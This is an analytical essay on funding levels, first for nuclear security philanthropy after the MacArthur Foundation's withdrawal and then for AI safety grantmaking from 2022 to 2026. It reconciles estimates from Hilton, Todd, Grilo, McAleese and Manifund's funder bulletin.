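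| United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs | About $10 million |
| US Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance | About $8 million |

These add up to roughly $3.8 billion, counting each euro as a dollar. The other $6 billion or so would have to come from the rest of the American government and from other countries. Hilton guesses that Russia and China each spend less than the United States, though perhaps not much less, and notes that their finances are opaque. He gives no separate figure for the $19.8 billion that the National Nuclear Security Administration spends on modernising weapons, because the effect of that spending on the risk is unclear.

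The step from $10 billion to $1 billion is a guess, and Hilton says he is "extremely uncertain" about it. He adds that $1 billion is close to 80,000 Hours' quality-adjusted figure for preventing pandemics, which was also a guess, by Gregory Lewis. The match is weak evidence that the two fields are equally crowded, since Lewis's guess may have influenced Hilton's.

Hilton puts philanthropic spending on nuclear security at $30 million a year in his summary and about $35 million in the main text. He concludes that donors and non-profits probably still have some good opportunities to take. He compares the $30 million with "at least $50 million" of philanthropic spending on preventing an AI catastrophe, which seems to be the old figure for 2020. With the $200 million to $300 million that forum commenters estimated for AI safety in 2022, the gap between the two fields is several times as wide.

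Hilton's headcounts differ as much as his spending figures. Dividing $1 billion by a salary of $50,000 gives 20,000 people, assuming all the money goes to salaries. Three of the largest non-profits in the field, the Arms Control Association, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and the Ploughshares Fund, have about 70 staff between them, and he guesses that another 30 or so people in the effective altruism community work on the issue. On the 80,000 Hours scale, nuclear security scores 3.4 for neglectedness if 20,000 people work on it and 8 if 100 do.

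### The loss of the MacArthur Foundation

The US-based MacArthur Foundation had supported nuclear work for about 40 years when it announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. (Todd and Hilton both give the year as 2020.) Christian Ruhl estimated the effect in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a July 2023 guide for donors. Philanthropic funding had averaged about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million. Its departure would cut the total by 32%, to about $32 million, which Ruhl rounds to $30 million. That is close to the $31 million GiveWell reported in 2013, although prices have risen by about a third since then.

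Ruhl took his figures from Alexandra Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), which Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund helped pay for. Toma used the database behind the *Peace and Security Funding Index* from Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group, which covers grants from private foundations, public charities and community foundations. The database defines "nuclear issues" loosely. One forum commenter noticed that the largest grant under that heading came from a US government agency and paid for the storage of spent nuclear fuel in Maryland.

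Estimates of MacArthur's contribution also vary. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports $100 million for 2015 to 2020, or nearly $17 million a year over six years. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts the figure at around $20 million a year. MacArthur estimated that it supplied about 45% of philanthropic money for non-profits working on nuclear issues, well above Ruhl's 32%.

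An average also hides large changes from year to year. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question from about 2022, lists annual totals from the same database:

| Year | Philanthropic funding ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | 49.8 |
| 2020 | 33.5 |
| 2021 | 27.2 |

Part of the 2018 peak may come from large multi-year grants, if the database records them in the year of the award. But funding had dropped to $33.5 million in 2020, before MacArthur announced its departure. MacArthur was still giving about $10 million a year in 2021, as part of a final $30 million programme. If the $27.2 million total for 2021 includes that money, other donors gave only about $17 million. Ruhl later cited a higher 2021 total, $32.1 million, which would leave about $22 million from other donors. Either way, $30 million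 may be too high for the years after MacArthur left, unless other donors increased their giving or the 2021 data were still incomplete.

The older 80,000 Hours profile put philanthropic funding in 2021 at $57 million to $190 million. Hilton's $30 million is at least 47% lower, but much of this apparent drop in funding probably comes from a change in what the estimators counted.

In June 2022, Toma expected total annual funding for nuclear security to fall by only about $5 million after 2023, to $42 million, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had announced that it would give about $10 million a year. That money was to come from FTX's Future Fund, which collapsed five months later. Longview had already hired two specialists to make the grants, but in 2023 they had only about $500,000 to allocate.

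### New donors since 2025

In April 2025, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, by then the largest private funder of nuclear security, launched a joint fund with several other donors. Its announcement, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025), put the commitment at up to $10.2 million. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that the group would distribute the money over two years and planned to raise more. That is up to $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give.

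Not all of this money is new. Carnegie promised up to $4 million of the total. Without Carnegie's share, the fund adds about $3.1 million a year, and some of that might have gone to nuclear work anyway, since Longview and Founders Pledge were already making nuclear grants. The other founding donors were PAX sapiens, which runs its own nuclear risk programme, and an anonymous donor. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, joined in January 2026.

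No one seems to have published a philanthropic total for 2025 or 2026, so Hilton's $30 million to $35 million is the most recent estimate. If other giving held steady and all of the joint fund's money was new, the total would be about $35 million to $40 million, still below the earlier average of $47 million. New donors have therefore probably filled only a small part of the gap.

The fund's first round gives a better idea of how much money the field could use. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), the fund received nearly 500 applications and awarded a total of $5.44 million to 12 projects. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the "promising proposals" at more than $68 million, about 12 times the amount awarded.

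Longview is raising money for this work, and a promising proposal isn't necessarily one that an expert would fund. In the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round for AI safety, the strongest proposals accounted for only about 7% of the money requested. The nuclear donors have not published a comparable cut-off. If even a quarter of the $68 million was for work that met a high standard, the first round would still have left more than $11 million of that work unfunded. The donors opened a second round in spring 2026.

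### Todd's gap and Grilo's 1.16%

Todd (2024), in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, estimated that philanthropic funding for nuclear security had fallen from $50 million to $30 million a year. He compared this with the $100 million budget of the film *Oppenheimer*. Open Philanthropy had not stepped in, because it had raised its standard for grants and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity. Todd suggested that smaller donors give Longview's two specialists $3 million a year or more to fund the best projects MacArthur had stopped funding.

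He had not examined individual projects, thought it unclear how much policy work could achieve, and did not claim that nuclear security was a better use of money than AI safety or biosecurity. He wrote that catastrophic biological risks and AI safety, among other causes, received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. That is doubtful for biology, because the forum count from the month before was only about $43 million a year specifically for catastrophic biological risks. By that count, nuclear security and biosecurity received similar amounts of private money.

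Grilo objected in a comment that Todd had left out nearly all the spending. For the total he used the older 80,000 Hours range of $1 billion to $10 billion, which he treated as a 90% confidence interval. He assumed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of spending follows a bell curve, and placed 5% of the probability below $1 billion and 5% above $10 billion. With spending in billions of dollars, the calculation is

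μ = (ln 1 + ln 10) / 2 = 1.151

σ = (ln 10 − ln 1) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.700

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = exp(1.396) = 4.04

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile. If every philanthropist left the field, total spending would fall by only 1.16% (Ruhl's $47 million divided by $4.04 billion). MacArthur's $15 million is 0.37% of the total.

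The inputs are too uncertain to justify three digits. If the true total is $1 billion, philanthropy provides 4.7% of it, and if it is $10 billion, 0.47%. Under the k/R rule, an estimator who is unsure about R should average 1/R instead of R. For Grilo's distribution, that average corresponds to spending of about $2.5 billion, which raises the philanthropic share to 1.9%. Grilo's main point still holds, because philanthropy is a small part of the total on any of these figures.

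### How much the withdrawal raised the value of a dollar

The effect of MacArthur's withdrawal depends on what R includes:

| What R includes | Before ($ million a year) | After ($ million a year) | Rise in the value of an extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, Todd's figures | 50 | 30 | 67% |
| Philanthropy, Ruhl's figures | 47 | 32 | 47% |
| Hilton's quality-adjusted total | 1,000 | 985 | 1.5% |
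| Grilo's mean | 4,040 | 4,025 | 0.4% |
| Total before quality adjustment | 10,000 | 9,985 | 0.15% |

If MacArthur gave $20 million a year instead of $15 million, Ruhl's total would fall to $27 million and the rise in the second row would be 74%. But counting total rather than philanthropic spending changes the result by a factor of more than 100, so better data on MacArthur's grants would not settle the disagreement.

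Suppose that each quality-adjusted government dollar uses up as many of donors' opportunities as w dollars of philanthropy, and that governments spend $4 billion. Then

R = philanthropy + w × $4 billion

Grilo's calculation sets w at 1, while a calculation that counts only philanthropy sets it at 0. If w is 10%, MacArthur's withdrawal raises the value of an extra dollar by 3.5%, and if w is 1%, by 21%. The withdrawal therefore makes a large difference only to a donor who believes that government money is almost useless as a substitute for philanthropy.

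Todd replied that he did not look only at philanthropy. He added a paragraph to his post accepting that a full account should include all resources, and argued that nuclear security was still about as neglected as biosecurity when all resources were counted. He also thought it useful to look at each kind of funding separately, because the aim is to find good grants. A donor can use a recent fall in funding to decide where to look, even if the fall barely changes the total.

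A donor could reasonably use MacArthur's withdrawal to look for good projects that have just lost their main supporter, and may find some quickly. Toma's data suggest where to look, since MacArthur was the main supporter of a number of organisations that had few other large funders. But a list of such projects doesn't show that the whole field has become a much better place to give.

### What the government total includes

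Several people on the EA Forum challenged the $4 billion itself. One called the 80,000 Hours figures "entirely made up", because the profile cited no source for them. Another thought that they probably included reactor safety and the upkeep of nuclear weapons, much of it "at best tangentially related" to preventing war. This commenter suggested adding up the relevant parts of the State Department and the Pentagon, and expected a much lower total. The State Department's arms control bureau, for example, had a budget of only $31.2 million in 2013. (Hilton's $8 million for the same bureau is lower still, which may mean that the two figures cover different costs.)

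Grilo answered that the footnote was explicitly about preventing nuclear war. He also defended the wider programmes, arguing that nuclear war becomes more likely as more countries acquire weapons, that countries need fissile material to build them, and that faulty systems could cause an accident. He added that his $4.04 billion was only 4.9% of the $82.9 billion that countries spent on nuclear weapons in 2022. This comparison is weak support because it doesn't show how much of the weapons budget reduces the risk, and some of it may increase the risk.

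A strict count from Hilton's list would include only the test-ban organisation, the United Nations disarmament office and the American arms control bureau, which together have about $143 million a year. If that were all the relevant government money, and each government dollar counted as much as a donor's, MacArthur's withdrawal would have raised the value of an extra dollar by about 9%. But this total is surely too low, because it leaves out diplomacy between nuclear powers and the systems that prevent unauthorised launches and detect false alarms. Governments pay for nearly all of that work, and some of it bears directly on the most dangerous scenarios.

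Critics also pointed out that a similarly broad count of AI spending could reach billions of dollars, since it would include government departments that regulate technology. Grilo accepted this but thought the quality-adjusted amount was still small and would not overturn his much larger estimate of the difference between AI and nuclear risk per dollar.

### Work that governments do not fund

The best argument for a low w is that donors pay people to challenge governments, which are unlikely to pay outsiders to lobby against their own weapons programmes. Toma compares philanthropy with the $63.4 billion a year the American government spends on its nuclear forces, and argues that a country's view of its own security can conflict with everyone else's interests. Hilton also doubts that official budgets are well directed. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, told him that rivalry between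 the American army, navy and air force affects military spending far more than strategy does.

The research behind the Nunn-Lugar Act gives this argument some support. Krepon, a veteran of arms control, recalls in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that no one had a plan for securing the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons as it broke up until foundation-funded experts at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution devised one. Krepon was urging foundations to give more, but the case is a good example of private money producing something that a much larger public budget had not.

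Grilo doubted that low philanthropic spending means high returns. He argued that returns should diminish with total spending on a problem, because otherwise governments would pay for the projects that donors support. He added that obvious projects may have gone unfunded for reasons an outsider can't see. The second point is fair, but the first assumes that governments look for the cheapest way to reduce the risk to everyone. The older profile discounted government spending because governments often don't do this.

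The new joint fund's grants suggest that w varies from project to project. The fund gave $190,000 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for work on relations between China and the West. Longview also supports unofficial talks, which can continue when official diplomacy has stopped and which governments can't easily replace. But the fund gave $473,500 for an estimate of China's nuclear programme based on public sources. The American government already publishes estimates of China's arsenal, so this work overlaps with public spending, though an independent estimate may be more credible abroad.

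Founders Pledge argues that philanthropic donors have severely neglected work on what happens after the first nuclear weapon explodes, such as stopping a small nuclear war from growing into a large one. Ruhl considers this work especially valuable because the largest wars would do disproportionate damage. The joint fund has since given $650,000 to the think tank New America to study whether deterrence can be restored after it fails. If Ruhl is right, a donor should judge this kind of work by its own small budget, much as Esvelt's argument implies for protective equipment in biosecurity.

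Grilo would prefer to set spending totals aside and estimate what particular grants achieve. Ruhl had already estimated that doubling the $32.1 million of philanthropic spending would save a life for every $1,550 added, or about 20,700 lives per year on average. That is about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, which save a life for every $5,000. Hilton's best guess is a 1 in 10 chance that a nuclear catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, which works out at a little over a million expected deaths a year. On that risk estimate, doubling philanthropy would have to reduce expected deaths by about 2% to match Ruhl's figure. A 2% reduction is not absurd, but there is little evidence for or against it, and Ruhl stresses that experts often don't know which measures would work.

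Todd agreed that such calculations were useful, but he thought scale, neglectedness and solvability were a more robust guide for someone who will spend years building expertise, because the best project in a field may change during that time. Grilo replied that the same skills would probably still be useful for the new best projects, and that one could assess a field by averaging estimates for several typical projects.

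### Why MacArthur left

A funder's withdrawal is better evidence of the value of new money if the funder left for reasons unrelated to results. Sanjay, of the charity analysts SoGive, had looked into replacing MacArthur's grants in 2020. Most of the experts he spoke to saw a good opportunity for donors, but many of them worked for organisations that depended on philanthropy. A minority thought MacArthur had left because it had spent a lot and achieved too little.

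The MacArthur Foundation's evaluation partly supports both views. According to the foundation, the evaluators found in 2020 that its grantees had contributed to credible policy proposals, small reductions in nuclear material and continued contact between governments. But they saw no clear route to the programme's main goals, which included an international agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

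Ruhl argued that critics had read too much into this finding. It concerned the foundation's recent focus on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, which had suffered from bad timing, including America's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. The evaluators had warned against applying the finding to the whole nuclear field. As he understood it, MacArthur left because of internal politics and changing priorities. If so, its departure is weak evidence that other nuclear work has low returns. The evaluation still gives a new donor a reason not to copy MacArthur's last strategy.

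Another commenter, tlevin, questioned the use of annual spending. Preventing nuclear war was a global priority for decades, and the experts, institutions and treaties from that period didn't disappear when one funder left. MacArthur had provided $460 million over three decades before its last major programme. If R includes past spending, even heavily depreciated, losing $15 million a year makes little immediate difference to it. Todd agreed that people often overlook past resources, and considered this a significant argument for AI safety, a much newer field.

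Some of what the earlier money built, such as treaties, can survive a bad year for grants, but specialists who lose their jobs may not return. Toma expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Chris Leong, another commenter, was less worried about losing people with decades of experience, because the field seemed stuck and newcomers might do better. But newcomers would also need funding, and Hilton reports that many people in the field already worry that few young people are entering it.

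## Counting AI safety grants, 2022 to 2026

Most estimates of AI safety spending since 2022 are sums of published grants. The totals are $200 million to $300 million for 2022, $111 million for 2024 and $566 million for 2025, and funders' plans for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion. Funding has grown, but these totals exaggerate both the fall in 2024 and the rise after it, because they cover different funders and kinds of work.

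### Two estimates for 2022

In the June 2023 discussion that Rockwell started, Thomas Larsen estimated, in what he called a "rushed comment", that the world had spent at least $200 million on AI safety. Among the grants on Open Philanthropy's website, he counted $15 million for academics, $13 million for something at MIT, $10 million each for the non-profits Redwood Research and Constellation, $5 million for the Center for AI Safety, and about $25 million for others. He added perhaps $100 million from FTX, $5 million from EA Funds (a set of funds that pool donations), and about $50 million for the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

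His list comes to more than that, at $233 million. He totalled the Open Philanthropy grants at about $65 million, but they add up to $78 million. He also left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

The FTX figure, however, is probably much too high. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese used the grant database of FTX's Future Fund to estimate that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. He left out later grants because many recipients had to return the money after the bankruptcy, and he warned that even $32 million could be an overestimate. With his estimate in place of the FTX figure, Larsen's list totals $165 million.

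Eli Rose, who worked on Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team, thought that Larsen had counted too little of Open Philanthropy's spending. The team funded efforts to bring people into work on humanity's long-term future, and Rose wanted to count 50% to 100% of its grants as AI safety. He found that grants labeled either AI safety or longtermist community-building came to about $155 million in 2022, picked 75% "at a whim", and got about $115 million. But that is 75% of the whole $155 million, so he seems to have discounted the AI safety grants too. If those were $78 million, applying the 75% only to the other $77 million would have given a total of about $136 million.

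| Item ($ million, 2022) | Larsen's list | With community-building | With less from FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, AI safety | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Open Philanthropy, 75% of community-building | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| FTX | 100 | 100 | 32 |
| Company safety teams | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| EA Funds | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 233 | 291 | 223 |

Linch then suggested a total of about $300 million, which is close to the second column, although neither he nor Rose had done this sum. The third column is probably more accurate if community-building counts, but it still leaves out SFF. Whether to count community-building is a matter of judgement, because a student group that Open Philanthropy funded in 2022 may have produced AI safety researchers, biosecurity specialists or neither.

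### McAleese's yearly totals

McAleese published his overview in 2023 and updated it in January 2025. He wanted to measure research on existential and similar risks from advanced AI, so he left out work on bias, privacy, misinformation and jobs. One commenter objected that policy work, information security and public campaigns also reduce these risks. McAleese added up the relevant grants in the main funders' databases and subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of the EA Funds, to avoid counting that money twice.

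For 2023 he found about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from SFF and $4.3 million from LTFF, about $80 million in total. Larsen had expected a sharp fall from 2022 because of FTX's collapse, and seems to have been right.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a total of $111.2 million for 2024. This includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), $9.9 million from OpenAI's Superalignment grants, $5 million from the Future of Life Institute, $4 million from LTFF, and $5.5 million from smaller sources. The remaining amount, almost $77 million, must be mostly from Open Philanthropy and SFF. If it is all theirs, they and LTFF gave about $81 million in 2024, almost exactly what they gave in 2023. On this definition, giving by the field's established donors had stopped growing, and the new money came from elsewhere.

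These counts record a grant when the funder awards it. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $11 million to a research centre at Berkeley for five years of work, and McAleese's chart shows all of it in 2021. This method is easier to check than Farquhar's, which counts money when researchers spend it, but it is a worse measure of current effort.

Counting money when a charity receives it would be even worse. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million, which McAleese left out of his chart. One reader expected the institute to give away a tenth of its money each year, raising the field's total by half, but it gave about $5 million in 2024 and $7.08 million in 2025.

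A table that another reader posted under McAleese's overview was probably too optimistic in the same way. Its total was $189 million, corrected from $169 million after someone noticed an addition error. It apparently included about $30 million for the Future of Life Institute in 2024, though a commenter doubted that the institute would spend nearly that much.

Even a careful count of grants doesn't measure how useful the work was. Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do, according to its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. OpenAI and Anthropic already use some of these tests. Measuring dangerous abilities is a sensible part of safety work, but some of the money may have gone to tests that the companies would otherwise have paid for themselves.

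### Manifund's bulletin

The most detailed current list is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where people post proposals and donors choose which to fund. Manifund compiled the list mainly for people who want to find grants, give money or work in grantmaking, and warns that many numbers are best guesses. The list doesn't include totals, but the rows in the 1 November 2026 version add up as follows.

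| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Planned spending on catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from at least $130 million in planned grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Goal in hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for several causes |
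| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | Target in a job posting |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | Main grant round, all causes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Mostly estimates from grants so far |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

An edition from the summer gave almost the same totals, about $554 million and $1.78 billion. Manifund later cut its forecast for Longview from $350 million to $200 million, more than doubled its forecasts for SFF and Lightcone Commons, and added Astralis, but these changes largely cancelled out.

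Longview's row shows how fragile such forecasts are. A running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) initially concluded that Longview had already tripled its giving, and doubled the half-year increase of $177 million to forecast the whole year. The current forecast of $200 million instead comes from a goal Longview has since removed from its website. If the running total was right, Longview had moved nearly that much by June. If it included promises or several years of payments, $200 million may be too high.

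Even Longview's giving in 2025 is uncertain. The organisation reported "over $50 million" on CEA's discussion forum, a staff member later said it was more than $60 million, and a job posting listed more than $75 million. The first figure may be lower because it is earlier. The $75 million covers everything Longview supports, including nuclear security.

### Coefficient Giving's share

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of Manifund's total for 2025 and 54% for 2026, so errors in its row affect the totals more than errors in all the small rows combined. Manifund took its $409 million figure for Coefficient Giving from the published grants of two funds. The AI fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the fund for a wider range of catastrophic risks lists 43 grants worth $85 million.

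Including the second fund probably inflates the figure, because some of its grants may have little to do with AI. But the figure also leaves out grants that Coefficient hasn't published. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone, which is more than all the AI fund's published grants combined. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* by Jacco (2025) warned that the database might be missing as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. Coefficient has since added more grants, so the gap is presumably smaller now.

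The list also changes after the year ends. The wider fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks around the end of September 2026, perhaps because staff changed the dates or categories of some grants. The $12 million drop is twice what Manifund gave in 2025.

Investments in companies are even harder to count. In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it normally gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in firms that its policy work might affect. The foundation says Coefficient plans to invest several hundred million dollars this way by late 2027. Someone who sorts grants by recipient could therefore record money for AI safety as money for malaria nets.

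### From $111 million to $566 million

Manifund's total for 2025 is five times McAleese's for 2024. Some of the increase comes from Longview, Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which account for $115 million of Manifund's total and which McAleese did not list separately. He left Longview out partly because much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy.

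Coefficient's row also covers more than the research McAleese counted. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's AI safety and community-building grants together were about twice its AI safety grants alone. If that was also true in 2024, the $77 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF would be up to about $150 million under the broader definition. The same two funders gave about $444 million in 2025, roughly three times as much. Longview's giving more than doubled over the same year. Twofold or threefold growth is therefore more believable than fivefold growth, though the 2022 ratio is a weak basis for correcting the 2024 figure.

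Manifund's forecast that giving will more than triple in 2026 has a similar flaw. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, although Astralis says it gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The funders with 2025 giving recorded expect their combined total to rise from $566 million in 2025 to about $1.44 billion in 2026, or about 2.5 times as much.

### Money for other causes

Manifund intends its table to cover only AI safety, but four of the largest forecasts come from budgets that also pay for other work. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks, which presumably include pandemics. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers the safety of AI models, but also defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic also gives to animal welfare and to work on reason and democracy. These three budgets and SFF's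 make up $1.41 billion of the $1.85 billion.

The share of SFF's funding that goes to AI is known fairly well because an analyst sorted its 2025 recommendations by cause. The analyst read the websites of 89 organisations and assigned each to one or two causes. For each cause, the lower estimate includes only organisations that clearly work mainly on it, the upper estimate adds those that do some work on it, and the best guess is the average of the two.

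| Cause | Best guess ($ million) | Range ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 29.4 | 28.2 to 30.6 | 86% |
| Biosecurity | 2.6 | 2.3 to 2.9 | 7% |
| Other catastrophic risks | 0.2 | 0.03 to 0.3 | Under 1% |
| Everything else | 2.1 | 1.3 to 2.9 | 6% |

So about $5 million of SFF's row for 2025 does not belong in a count of AI safety. The error is small, but the split also shows that a large donor to existential risk reduction now gives little to biosecurity or nuclear security. At most $300,000 went to all catastrophes other than AI and pandemics, including nuclear war. The analyst had the impression that SFF used to spread its money more widely, though AI dominated even then.

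No such breakdown exists for the larger 2026 budgets. If a fifth of the $1.41 billion went to other causes, Manifund's total would fall to about $1.57 billion. That would still be well above Todd's upper estimate of $1 billion for alignment and control, but Manifund's total also includes policy work and training, which Todd's narrower category does not.

### The same dollar in two rows

Manifund says some of the money may be counted twice, but not enough to change the overall picture. The overlaps that can be traced support this. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund's website in the first ten months of 2026, nearly 40% of all donations made there. LTFF, which closed in August, put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, and that money seems to be in both rows. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and now also makes grants, has a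 $25.6 million grant from Coefficient. Even if Coefficient paid for all of the $11 million that BlueDot should give away in 2026, these three overlaps would come to about $16 million, less than 1% of the total.

The rows for Longview and Astralis could contain larger overlaps, since both mostly move other donors' money. Together they account for $300 million of the forecast, and neither publishes a full list of who gave what.

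Adding up recipients' announcements would cause far more double counting. For instance, the research group FAR.AI reported funding commitments from Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences and others in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The three funders named here already have rows in Manifund's table, and FAR.AI may spend the money over several years.

Manifund has also built a database of individual grants, called Trace, which listed $3.5 billion of AI safety funding in November 2026. That total covers many years, so it can't be compared with the annual figures. It was $2.8 billion when Trace launched in August, and much of the rise must come from adding older grants. Manifund mostly uses AI to label grants by cause, and fills gaps with its own guesses for funders that don't report. It estimates that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given $47 million,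 but Trace lists individual grants for only 9% of that.

### Grants announced since the summer

Coefficient's grants are the most important test of the forecast for 2026. By mid-October, its two funds had published 88 grants worth about $287 million. Coefficient had also announced three large grants not included in that figure: $160 million for Resolution, a research organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The total is about $527 million, a little over half of the planned $1 billion. The real figure is probably higher, since Coefficient often publishes grants late.

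Resolution's grant is Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Part of Resolution began as Timaeus, a research group that started in 2023 with $143,000 from four of Manifund's regrantors, people who choose grants on behalf of donors. Kairos, which trains people for the field, has announced $50 million from Coefficient for two years, though this grant may already be in the published lists. Since some of these grants cover two years, the field's work will grow more slowly than its grants.

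Two of the smaller funders have much larger grant rounds than they predicted. SFF expected its main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but in September it recommended $63 million. Almost half of that came from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Coefficient's grants. Lightcone Commons, a new service that helps several donors choose grants together, expected a first round of $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million. It has not published a list of grants, although one recipient has announced a $275,000 grant.

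The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million remains unverified. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Inside Philanthropy reported in September that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, including medical research. The foundation's goal of $1 billion in a year counts grants that it approves, so it could meet the goal without charities having received $1 billion.

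The documented total rises to about $670 million after adding SFF's round, the $60 million that Astralis says it had raised for 2026 by August, and the grants BlueDot and Manifund have already made. That is more than the total for all of 2025, even though two months of 2026 remain and the count is missing several large funders. This is strong evidence that giving has grown, but nearly two thirds of the $1.85 billion is still only planned.

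New money has also come from funders not listed in the table. In October, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing that it values at $250 million over five years for safety and security research in Britain. At $50 million a year, this would be the seventh-largest entry in the table, though NVIDIA's valuation may exceed what it costs the company to provide the computing. In September, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, of which Manifund attributes about $10 million to 2026. Such pledges may not be fulfilled. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the plan seems never to have materialised.

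### Whether funders can spend the money well

The number of people who choose grants matters more when funding grows quickly. Manifund estimates that the funders in its table have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff working on AI safety, including support staff. Spending $1.85 billion would mean about $13 million for each of them. The OpenAI Foundation has named three people on its AI resilience team, and its spending would come to more than $80 million for each of them. A funder can handle such sums by making a few very large grants, but small projects may then get little attention.

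A small grant round in July 2026 suggests that good small projects still lack money. Grantmaking.ai, which Manifund hosts, received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and 33 received grants, averaging about $30,000 each. At that average, funding the other 58 would have cost less than $2 million, about 0.1% of the giving that Manifund expects for the year. The reviewers may have been generous, but the field as a whole clearly had enough money to fund those projects.

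The head of the company that runs SFF's much larger round said that the process had caused confusion and delays, and that some applicants its evaluators had recommended did not get funding through it. If more money mainly creates longer queues, the next dollar will do less good than the k/R rule implies, at least until funders hire more staff.

The $1.85 billion total also doesn't show the gaps left by the largest donor. A recommender in an earlier SFF round reported that Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund Coefficient, had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems might be sentient, and outreach to high schools.

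### Company laboratories and governments

Grant records miss most of the safety work inside AI companies, so McAleese estimated it separately. He asked what the companies' safety teams would cost if they were independent non-profits, using

cost = number of researchers × median salary × 2

McAleese doubled the salary to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. He chose that multiplier as a compromise between the ratios of total expenses to wages in two non-profits' tax returns, which were 1.6 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 at Redwood Research. His model gave $32 million a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Using Redwood's ratio would have raised the estimate to about $53 million, close to the $50 million Larsen guessed. McAleese thought his figure was probably too low because companies spend more on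 computing.

Both estimates are badly out of date. McAleese assumed 10 to 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, which had 164 employees on LinkedIn when he checked. At his estimated cost of $600,000 per researcher, every extra hundred researchers would add $60 million a year. Safety spending is also hard to separate from product development. Companies train models to follow instructions partly to make them safer and partly to make them easier to sell, and a broad definition of safety could put company spending above the total of all the grants in Manifund's table.

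McAleese's model gave a range of $220,000 to $64 million a year for universities, depending on whether it included work funded from outside effective altruism. He chose a conservative $1 million and added $10 million from the NSF for 2023. Open Philanthropy provided half of the NSF money in one year, so not all of it was public. Another writer argued that universities contribute about as much as effective altruism does, even after a steep discount, because so many academics study how to make AI systems transparent and reliable.

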